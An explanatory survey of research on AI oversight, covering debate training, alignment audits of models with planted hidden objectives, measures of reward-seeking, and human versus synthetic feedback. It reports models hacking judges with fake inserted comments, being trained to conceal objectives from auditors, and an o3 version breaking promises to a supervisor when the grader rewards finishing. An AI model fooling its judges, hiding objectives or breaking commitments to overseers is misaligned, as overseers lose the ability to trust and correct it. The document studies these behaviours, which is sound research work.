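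The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage was not enough. Because the two conditions always held or failed together, the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone, and Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis.

In the successful pairings, debate seems to have made judges better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, not just more sceptical. It reduced the share of wrong solutions they accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed the share of right solutions they rejected. A judge who had only become more sceptical would have rejected more of both. The difference matters because scepticism alone can raise macro-F1, which could exaggerate the effect of debate. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts 90% of them at random gets a macro-F1 of about 0.40, while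 one who accepts half at random gets 0.50.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairings. A developer who only wants a better label could therefore skip the rest of the debate, but would first need some problems with known answers to check whether the critic is better than the judge.

### Training against a judge

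All of these experiments used models that were already trained. Training models to debate is a harder test because it gives them thousands of chances to discover what fools the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training debaters improved judge accuracy, after an earlier attempt had found no significant gain. But developers want better verdicts only as a means to a model that gives better answers.

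Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured the answers themselves. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is RLHF with a language model in place of the human labellers. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well. Each round of their debate has four steps:

1. A solver writes out a solution to a competition maths problem and gives a final answer.
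2. A critic reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining share.

The solver and the critic are the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different prompts, and the model learns from both roles. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed during training. On its own, the judge solves 66.7% of the held-out problems. The model in training starts slightly below that but soon overtakes the judge, a situation that oversight of advanced systems would also have to handle.

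Kenton and colleagues had the true answers to all the problems but used them only to measure the results, except in a separate training run that rewarded the solver for matching the true answer. They did this run to find out how well the model could do with perfect feedback. In another comparison, the judge rewarded a solver without hearing from a critic.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
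|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge after reading a critique | 74.74% |
| True answers | 77.30% |

The share of the gap that debate recovers is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45.

This is a performance gap recovered, but weak-to-strong studies measure the gap from a different starting point, the weak supervisor's own accuracy. If the gap here were measured from the judge's 66.7%, training with the judge alone would recover 56% of it and debate would recover 76%.

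The 45% figure is imprecise because it is the ratio of two small differences. The run with true answers happened only once, and if its real peak were 75.85%, the lower end of the 95% interval, debate would have recovered about 66%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

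### What the answer key revealed

Without a critic, the solver overoptimized its reward, which kept climbing after accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps. A developer without true answers can't find the peak, so this stability makes the critic more useful than the two-point gain in peak accuracy suggests.

The true answers also made it possible to follow the judge's own performance. Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge who is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts have no connection with the truth. If a judge accepts a right solutions and b wrong ones, and rejects c right solutions and d wrong ones, the coefficient is

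(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)).

With invented numbers for 100 solutions, reward hacking might look like this:

| Stage of training | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Share accepted | True accuracy | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 65 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 75% | 70% | 0.63 |
| Late | 64 of 65 | 28 of 35 | 92% | 65% | 0.32 |

Without an answer key, the developer would see only that the share of accepted solutions had risen from 75% to 92%, which looks like progress. In the real experiment, the coefficient declined steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one.

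Transcripts show that without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver didn't develop these tricks, but it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed.

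### Why the critic had to be brief

The critic can also hack the judge. In early experiments without a length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Khan and colleagues had seen the same bias in model judges and also imposed word limits. In a shorter account with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the solver's accuracy collapsed in those early runs. This makes sense because if the judge rejects nearly everything, a right solution gets hardly more reward than a wrong one, so the solver has little to learn from.

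Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, kept training stable but may leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error. The standard prompt told critics to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode this instruction, and even with the limits they rarely conceded by late in training. Many correctly pointed out missing steps, while others quibbled about the wording of the problem or resorted to bold type and capital letters.

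Brown-Cohen and Kenton think the critic can argue one side regardless of the facts, as a lawyer might, as long as this teaches the solver to give correct answers. They accept this because developers would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the debate. However, they worry that limiting the critic may also suppress valid objections.

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026, and their critics learned to mislead the judge with harsh but baseless criticism. In one version, the critic first agreed with the solution and then condemned it in its final message. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solver's accuracy kept rising. This can happen because reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward. A judge that accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones makes many mistakes, but it still trains the solver to favor correct solutions.

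Kenton and colleagues think the two studies differ partly because Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve. To leave room for improvement, Wells and colleagues had to restrict how long the model could reason. But Kenton and colleagues also saw critics take over when critiques could be any length. Largely in agreement with Wells and colleagues, they now expect debate training to end in judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

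More debate can help when the judge is weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. Adding a rebuttal by the solver then raised accuracy nearly to the level the normal judge had reached with a critique alone. With the normal judge, preliminary experiments showed no benefit from a rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues found much the same for finished models.

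A further experiment used the true answers to train only the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but it improved slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. So the critic could learn to recognize more errors than it could get the judge to accept, and a better critic alone may not close the remaining gap.

### Questions nobody can check

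Mathematics was a convenient choice because it has an answer key, but a developer with an answer key doesn't need debate. The argument for using mathematics as a substitute for tasks without a key is that only the comparison run used the key in training. The same procedure could run unchanged on research proposals or long legal documents, but it might not work equally well. A judge can test a claim about a particular step in a proof, but on a matter of judgment, a weak argument may sound as good as a strong one. Kenton and colleagues regard this as the most important open question about their results.

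The maths problems may have been harder than necessary because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer. A judge who found an error might therefore have had to solve the problem again, whereas the theory of debate only requires the judge to settle a small disputed point.

The answer key also helped the researchers choose their method. They tried showing the judge two solutions to compare, and making the solver write in numbered steps. Both did worse than training with the judge alone, and the solver learned to hack the judge faster when the judge compared solutions. On questions without a key, a developer would have seen the rewards rise and might have picked one of these methods. Without true answers, a developer can easily notice a critic that wins every debate, but a slow decline in the quality of accepted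 solutions is harder to notice.

It is also unclear whether the developer could fix the method on mathematics and then apply it elsewhere. The gap between the reward on training problems and on new ones was much smaller when the reward came from a judge than when it was based on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skill is more specific to the question. If so, a model that learned to fool the judge on a few questions could probably use the same tricks on many others. The judge may also need to be a person. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate made people more accurate but had mixed effects on model judges.

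For tasks without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training small models and measuring the results with a stronger judge that takes no part in training. This would reuse the gold reward model design, including the risk that the stronger judge shares blind spots with the judge used in training.

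## Models given a hidden objective for others to find

A debate judge decides whether an answer is right, but a model can give right answers for the wrong reasons. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) compares such a model to a corporate spy who performs well at work while secretly pursuing power. An alignment audit investigates whether a seemingly well-behaved model has an objective its developers did not intend. Researchers test audits on model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a known flaw or hidden objective.

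### An audit by four teams

Planting an objective is harder than planting a habit, because training reinforces particular behaviours and the experimenters can't directly choose the general aim behind them. Marks and colleagues wanted a model that does whatever it expects reward models to score highly, even when users would not want it. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku three kinds of further training:

- Synthetic documents, such as fake news stories and paper abstracts, described 52 invented errors that reward models make. According to these documents, for example, reward models prefer recipes with chocolate and penalize advice to see a doctor.
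- Imitation and then reinforcement learning taught the model to exploit 47 of the errors. The other five never came up in this training.
- Reinforcement learning also taught the model to conceal its objective, using prompts that tried to extract a confession.

The model exploited the remaining five errors more and more as training went on, which a model with 47 separate habits would have no reason to do. In another check, it received several news articles, one of which reported a new preference, such as a liking for needless code blocks, and then answered a question about a different article. It was more likely to add code blocks when the report attributed the preference to reward models rather than to, say, mathematicians. The original Claude 3.5 Haiku showed almost no such difference.

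Four teams then audited the model without knowing how it had been made. The model had an odd habit of ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself. To succeed, a team had to explain that this habit exploited reward model errors, and to list more than 90% of those errors.

| Team | Access | What led the team to the synthetic documents | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | An internal feature that responds to talk of reward model errors | 1.5 |
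| 2 | The same | A catalogue of odd behaviours, then the same kind of feature | 31 |
| 3 | Model weights and training data only | Hints from the model's replies, then a keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Queries to the model only | Never found them | More than 70 |

A sparse autoencoder splits a network's internal activity into many features, and an auditor interprets a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Team 1's only active member ran the model on a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at the features that responded. One of these features led the member to the synthetic documents, which made up only one in 10,000 of the pretraining texts that the teams received. Team 3 wrote the opening of the model's reply as a private note about what the model should remember not to mention. Some of the model's continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford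 study, the supposed source of the fictional errors.

Team 4 listed fewer than 15% of the model's odd behaviours. It could not rule out that someone had directly trained the model to do each one, whereas a team with the training data could see that it contained no examples of some of these behaviours.

Team 1's quick success does not show that the autoencoder, a tool for reading a model's internals, uncovered something the model knew and concealed. Marks and colleagues later searched the training data for texts similar in meaning to Team 1's sentence, using a small, unrelated language model instead of the audited one, and a synthetic document ranked 20th. The autoencoder did work in some cases where such a search failed, such as a conversation in which the model slipped chocolate into a recipe. The bigger limitation is that the training data contained documents that described the secret outright,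 and an objective that emerged gradually from ordinary training would leave no such documents to find.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B with the same documents. They replaced imitation and reinforcement learning with DPO, then used DPO again to train the model not to confess. In the original study, two simple tricks had revealed information about the reward model errors. Having the model write the user's next message as well as its own worked in 1.2% of outputs, and having it continue a third-person text about the assistant worked in 11.4%. Both tricks worked on the replica before it was trained not to confess, but almost never afterwards.

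A feature from a public autoencoder for the ordinary Llama model still responded when the replica exploited an error and when it read the synthetic documents. In the ordinary model, this feature mostly responds to chemistry and technology. Sheshadri and colleagues ran no auditing game, so nobody knows whether an auditor would have realized what the feature meant.

### Fifty-six planted models and an automated auditor

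Testing a tool on one model with a planted behaviour can't show how well the tool works in general, and human auditors can't repeat an audit of the same model once they know the answer. *AuditBench* therefore uses many models and an AI agent as the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of its 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained one version on chat transcripts that demonstrate the behaviour, and the other on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model called PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. All the models then play the part of PRISM-4.

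Each of these versions also received one of two kinds of training against confession, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. In one, the model imitates replies that contain no confession. The other, KTO, also lowers the probability of replies that do. Sheshadri and colleagues found that before either kind of training, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and models trained on transcripts on about 9%. KTO lowered these rates to about 2% and 1%.

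The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions a model and then makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another language model judges whether any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
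| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor has begun, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than chat, with success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%, partly because the agent seldom used them well. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it. Steering towards honesty did harm because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed the false leads.

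The averages combine very different results for different ways of planting the objective. With the helper, plain-text continuation succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the imitation training and 82.6% on those with KTO. Since the overall figure is 58.0%, it must have succeeded in only about 31% of runs on the transcript-trained models. This makes sense if the technique mostly gets models to produce text like their training documents, because a model that has learned to write about PRISM-4 will readily write more about it.

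Averaged over all tools, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group (documents and imitation) to 22.2% on the hardest (transcripts and KTO). On the hardest group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or change the model's internal activity would have looked useful if tested only on the easiest group, where they raised success by about 7 points, but they lowered it slightly on the models trained with KTO.

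Transcripts can also reveal a hidden objective. One planted behaviour is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent rarely noticed this in ordinary chat, but when models with the behaviour wrote messages in the user's place, they wrote some as users who said they worked at Anthropic. With the helper model and the imitation training, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one.

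Success rates on *AuditBench* also overstate success in a real audit. With ten guesses, one could be right by luck, and because every model has a planted behaviour, the score doesn't measure false alarms.

### Traces that narrow training leaves

These leaks have a likely common cause. To plant a behaviour, researchers usually fine-tune a finished model on a large amount of text about a single subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this changes the model's internal activity even when it reads something unrelated. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on the first five tokens (words or pieces of words) of 10,000 random web texts and computed, for each position,

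δ = average of (activity after fine-tuning − activity before fine-tuning).

They translated δ into the words it most resembles, and they also added a multiple of it to the model's activity while the model answered ordinary requests. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When they asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began a text about a cake-baking method.

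A GPT-5 agent then tried to work out what each of 33 planted models had learned. With the results from δ and up to five questions to the models, it identified the broad subject or aim for 91% of them. An agent with up to 50 questions but no access to δ did so for 39%. Both agents did worse on the details. The agent with δ scored at least 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 for 30% of the models, and the agent without it did so for 1%.

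Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can predict the texts better by making words about cakes more likely in every context. They tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activity that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the original model. The fine-tuned models then predicted their training texts less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better. Broad training like that used to turn a language model into an assistant left little or no trace.

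Such models are therefore too easy a test for some auditing methods. A method can identify the subject of the last, narrow round of training without detecting an objective, and an objective that developed during varied training might not leave this trace. The comparison also requires a copy of the model from just before it acquired the flaw, or at least an earlier version. A developer who suspects a flaw but doesn't know when it arose may not have a suitable copy.

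One remedy is to mix unrelated texts into the training data. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, adding one unrelated text for every ten about the false facts weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. But some models also learned the false facts less well, most clearly a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, separated these two effects. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines when military matters come up. They adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The models still differed greatly in how easily four tools for reading internal activity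 revealed the quirk, and the ranking of the training methods changed from quirk to quirk.

Dilution did not reliably make the quirk harder to find. In eight comparisons with one of the tools, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made it substantially harder to find in two, substantially easier in two, and made little difference in four. Part of the benefit that Minder and colleagues saw may therefore have come from planting the facts more weakly, though the two studies also used different models and measures.

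Two other changes made the quirks harder to find. One was to work the quirk into the data for preference training the model would have had anyway, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise. The other was to train a second model, built on a different base, only on the outputs of the first. The activation oracle from the dilution comparisons, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% in those trained on their outputs. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the second model learns the quirk from fairly ordinary text and so does not pick up the odd style of the original training data. The models had only about 1 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to larger ones.

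### Testing a measure before using it on o3

A planted objective can also show whether a measurement method works. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure how far a model does what it believes its grader rewards, instead of what its users or developers want. The grader is whatever process scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the developers.

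Their solution is to change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour follows. They do this with synthetic documents, because a capable model might not believe a claim in the prompt or might recognize it as a test. They train two copies of the model. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers a feature f, such as a compact way of writing lists in Python, while some other authority D, such as the developer's leadership, prefers the alternative. The second copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Then

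grader gap = rate of f (grader prefers f, D prefers the alternative) − rate of f (grader prefers the alternative, D prefers f).

If the first copy uses the compact form 90% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean the model sides with D. To compare tasks, Højmark and colleagues replace each rate p with its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because a rate near 0 or 100% has little room to move. On this scale, a rise from 98% to 99% is larger than one from 50% to 60%.

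The method needs two opposed authorities because an earlier version with only one did not work. The researchers had trained models to please a known authority and expected each to respond most strongly to documents about that authority, but the models responded about equally to documents about any authority. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required the compact form and reasoned that the leadership must want it too. If the researchers had not planted the disposition themselves, they might have mistaken such a response for a preference for European law.

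The version with two authorities did better. The researchers fine-tuned three models from gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On one of four sets of coding tasks, made up of short Python problems, the gap was in favour of the right authority for all three models.

They also tried the method on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to exploit flaws in how tasks are scored. The average grader gap was 86 points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. According to a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the other model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly. These results are weaker evidence than those for the three planted dispositions, because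 a model can learn a particular way of cheating without aiming to satisfy the grader.

Højmark and colleagues then applied the measure to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run without safety training. On coding style, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow over the run. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, so the model had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

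In one test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't finish the task without it.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite of what the grader rewards, so the late version looks very honest when it believes honesty is rewarded and very dishonest when it believes dishonesty is. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate of broken promises well below where it started, probably because so much of their text is about honesty. The difference between the two conditions is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

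The planted models only partly support these conclusions, because the researchers tested the measure on coding style in other models, not on honesty in o3. Documents about one authority might also be more persuasive than those about another, although the researchers matched them for length, number and tone.

### Removing an objective or only hiding it

Once auditors have found an objective, developers will want to train it away. But a model that stops misbehaving in tests may still have the objective, and further training might bring the behaviour back. Planting the objective makes it easier to study whether training has removed it, because the experimenters know what to look for afterwards.

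An ongoing project from 2026 compared five training methods for this purpose. The experimenters first trained models to follow a cue in multiple-choice questions, such as a code snippet that reveals which answer the grader will accept, until they followed it almost every time. They then retrained these models on similar questions with the same cues but correct answers. The table gives the range over three kinds of cue.

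| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of correct answers | 63–74 | 88–94 | 88–90 |
| DPO | 0–4 | 0–3 | 1–68 |
| PPO | 0 | 0–75 | 0–2 |
| GRPO | 0 | 0–57 | 0–1 |
| Self-distillation | 0–8 | 11–70 | Not tested |

The figures are percentage-point drops in the rate of following the cue. Plain imitation reduced the rate most. With reinforcement learning (PPO or GRPO), the same training could remove most of the behaviour with one random seed and none of it with another.

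GRPO has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. It fails when every answer follows the cue, because all the scores are then equal and there is nothing to reinforce. DPO fails because its loss depends only on how the probabilities change relative to the starting model. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of one in a billion, and training raises this to one in a million. With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.001, but the model still follows the cue almost every time.

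Imitation seems to have removed the behaviour, not just hidden it. In a control experiment, the retrained models followed the cue in 26% to 34% of cases, no more often than models that had never learned to follow it. Further training on ordinary questions did not bring the behaviour back. But on questions from outside the retraining data, the models still followed the cue 47% of the time on average, with wide variation. The removal may therefore be less complete than the control suggests.

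The test also favoured imitation, because the retraining used exactly the cues that the experimenters had planted. Developers who don't know the objective could not build such a dataset. It is also unclear whether a habit of following a cue amounts to an objective, since the project had no check like the five held-out errors. The largest model, GPT-OSS-20B, already followed the three cues in 89% to 98% of cases before any training, so there was little left to plant.

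### Are planted models too strange to learn from?

Some researchers who build model organisms worry that the training damages the models. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) tested several public collections, including *AuditBench*. Most of the models expressed less coherent preferences than the models they were trained from, and many followed instructions less well, even when they still did well on a standard knowledge test.

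Some also reproduced their training texts for no apparent reason. The team collected 18,584 outputs from document-trained *AuditBench* models built on Qwen, without telling the models they were PRISM-4. In 15.2% of the outputs, the model mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 of these, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also described the planted behaviour as established fact. If the sample is representative, about 3 in every 100 outputs reveal the planted behaviour without any auditing technique.

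In the discussion that followed, one of *AuditBench*'s builders replied that the Qwen models had been deliberately trained on a format without written reasoning, which probably explains the broken reasoning that Arcadia Alignment had also reported. The benchmark's main results come from the Llama models. Another commenter thought most of the evidence for damage was weak, because a model trained to speak in verse can be expected to follow precise instructions less well, and the drops in knowledge-test scores were small. The commenter agreed, however, that the quirks are too conspicuous for testing auditors.

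That last point matters most for *AuditBench*. Another group of commenters had found similar leaks in many other public model organisms. Their tool has a model produce many texts, then picks out those that are least likely under a trusted reference model compared with the model that wrote them. Using it, their auditor found the planted behaviour on *AuditBench* 73% of the time on average, better than with any of the benchmark's own tools. They consider this a problem because a future model that was really deceptive would not leak its training data in this way.

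How much realism matters depends on the purpose. The discussion of *Three types of model organism* distinguishes worst-case organisms, which should be at least as hard to deal with as the real problem but need not be realistic, from constructed ones, which should resemble the real case but need not be hard. A model that readily repeats its training documents is a poor example of either. *on model organisms 1* objects to the name "model organism". Biologists find their model organisms in nature and study them because they share ancestors with other species, whereas a model with a planted flaw is more like a mouse with a gene removed. Studying such a mouse can show what the gene does, but not how often the mutation occurs in the wild.

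*I support the “focus on downstream tasks” pivot* argues that artificial problems will usually be a better guide than flaws that arise naturally in current models, because future systems will differ from today's in important ways, such as being aware of their situation and possibly scheming against their developers. For example, writing the start of a model's reply may work on current models only because they don't guard against it. Experimenters can train a model with a planted objective to resist this trick before any natural model does. The replica on Llama hardly ever confessed after its concealment training, even when the questioner wrote the start of its reply.

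## Where planted tests have been checked against people

A few studies have run the same method with feedback from people and with artificial feedback from programs or language models to see how the results differ. Even when they differ, a test with artificial feedback might rank methods correctly but get their scores wrong, or show when training starts to do harm but not how good the model will be. So far, rankings have usually agreed between the two kinds of feedback better than scores have.

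### A crowd and a program train the same walker

Metcalf and colleagues trained their simulated walker to stand, walk or run, using labels either from people or from the usual synthetic labeller, which compares total reward. The human labellers read a description of the task and chose the clip that showed it better, declared a tie, or said they could not tell. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label. In either case, the labels arrived in ten rounds of 100 pairs over the first 190,000 steps of training. The agents then trained for another 310,000 steps without new labels.

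The table gives each agent's score as a share of what an agent earned by training on the written reward directly.

| Part of training | Labels | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to step 190,000 | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After step 190,000 | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Synthetic and human labels worked about equally well while new labels were still coming in. After that, the agents trained on synthetic labels did better, especially at standing, where the agents trained on human labels hardly improved. Metcalf and colleagues think people become less able to guide an agent once its behaviour resembles the target.

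People did better at the very start. In a separate test, people and the program labelled the same clips of nearly random movement, and new agents trained briefly on the rewards learned from those labels. With human and synthetic labels respectively, the agents scored 0.66 and 0.54 for standing, 0.87 and 0.69 for walking, and 1.01 and 0.96 for running. This is probably because people often declared a tie between two equally useless clips, while the program always picked one, however small the difference in reward.

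People and the program agreed on only 58% of these first pairs for running, yet the two running scores were close. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that good results don't require strong agreement. Agreement may matter more than this suggests, because over all of training it was lowest for standing, the task with the largest gap between final scores.

Careless labelling is an unlikely cause of that gap. A majority of 50 removes most individual mistakes, and people agreed with one another more in the late rounds than in the early ones. They may have shared an idea of how to stand well that differs from the written reward. If so, the comparison is unfair to them, because the written reward both produced the synthetic labels and scored the finished agents. The comparison shows that human labels were worse for training agents to meet the written reward, but not whether they were worse for training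 agents to do what people want. To find that out, the researchers could have asked new people to compare the finished agents.

The score also misses things that people might care about. One agent that learned to walk from human labels had both feet off the ground at the same time, which makes its gait a run, but the average score for walking was still 0.80.

The study used only one learning method, so it can't show whether methods would rank the same with feedback from people as with feedback from programs. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) offers some evidence on this. Its method, which learns from ratings of single behaviours, kept its advantage in learning speed and final reward when the ratings came from people. It did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones, even though people often gave different ratings to behaviours that earned similar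 amounts of the written reward.

### Total reward or good decisions

People may also compare clips by something other than total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, by Knox and colleagues, gives the example of two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash badly into the wall, but the clip ends first. In the other, the car escapes such a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because only the scrape incurs a penalty within the clips, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

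Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far the decisions fall short of the best ones available. If every action has a certain outcome,

regret = value of the starting position − (rewards in the clip + value of the final position),

where the value of a position is the most reward that an agent could still earn from there. Suppose a crash costs 50 points and a scrape costs 5. The first car starts in a position worth 0 and ends in one worth −50, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 50) = 50. The second car starts where a scrape is the best possible outcome, so that position is worth −5. It pays the 5 points and ends in safety, so its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0.

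Researchers taught people the rules and rewards of a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. Each move loses 1 or 2 points, reaching the destination earns 50, and hitting a sheep loses 50. Fifty people then gave 1,812 preferences between short clips. The reward was a planted target that the human labellers knew, so the researchers could see how people turn a known reward into preferences.

| Assumption about the labeller | Error in predicting the preferences | Typical probability given to the person's actual choice |
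|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Total reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the error, an average negative logarithm, back into a probability. Regret predicted people better, but neither assumption predicted them well.

With about 180 or more preferences, both assumptions always led to a nearly optimal policy, but with fewer, the regret assumption did so more often. Even this result makes the total-reward assumption look better than it should, because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help it. Without that batch, it led to policies worse than moving at random.

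A synthetic labeller that adds up rewards hides this problem because the learner correctly assumes that it judges this way. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that many methods make the same assumption about real people. What should replace that assumption is not settled. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), people judge a clip by its rewards plus their own estimate of what will follow, which may be mistaken. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between total reward and regret.

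There may be no single right answer, because the way people compare clips depends on how researchers ask them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to move people towards one rule or the other in the delivery game. Displaying each clip's total or regret shifted people's preferences towards the rule based on that number, although nobody told them to use it. Teaching people either rule also worked. Changing the wording of the question had a significant effect in only some cases.

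Developers of a real system can't show labellers the true reward, because they don't know it. They can train the labellers, but the training may not carry over to a new task. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people a rule in the delivery game and then collected their preferences in a different game, only the training on total reward still had an effect. They suspect that learning to judge regret and then learning a new game tired people out. It may therefore be easier to teach people to judge by total reward, as the usual synthetic labeller does, than to teach them to judge decisions consistently.

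### Do the same training methods win?

For language models, the best-known check of a simulated labeller is *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023). They built 13 simulated annotators by giving several language models different instructions and examples. For training, they reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. They trained models on these labels, then had the same annotators, without the added noise, compare the models' answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. They repeated the training and evaluation with crowdworkers in place of the simulated annotators.

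The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.98. This figure includes models that the researchers had not trained, so the only difference for those was who judged the answers. They were also easy to rank, since people preferred GPT-4's answers to the older model's 69.8% of the time and the untuned LLaMA's only 6.5% of the time. Without them, the correlation was 0.94, based on six models:

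| Training | Win rate in simulation | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 answers | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (imitating best-of-n answers) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Imitation of 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Imitation of 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Further imitation of preferred answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The published figure is correct. The only disagreement is that the two plain imitation models swap places, and one such swap among six models gives 0.94. Neither of those models learned from preferences, so the other four matter more for judging alignment methods, and their order was the same in simulation and with people. Four methods would match in order by chance one time in 24, so this is encouraging but not strong evidence. DPO tied with PPO in simulation, but the researchers did not test it with people. They also left out two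 methods that had done poorly during development, so the comparison could not show whether the simulator had underrated them.

A shared bias may have contributed to the agreement. Both the crowdworkers and the simulated annotators preferred longer answers, and training on preferences made answers longer. Choosing the best of 16 answers, for example, raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters.

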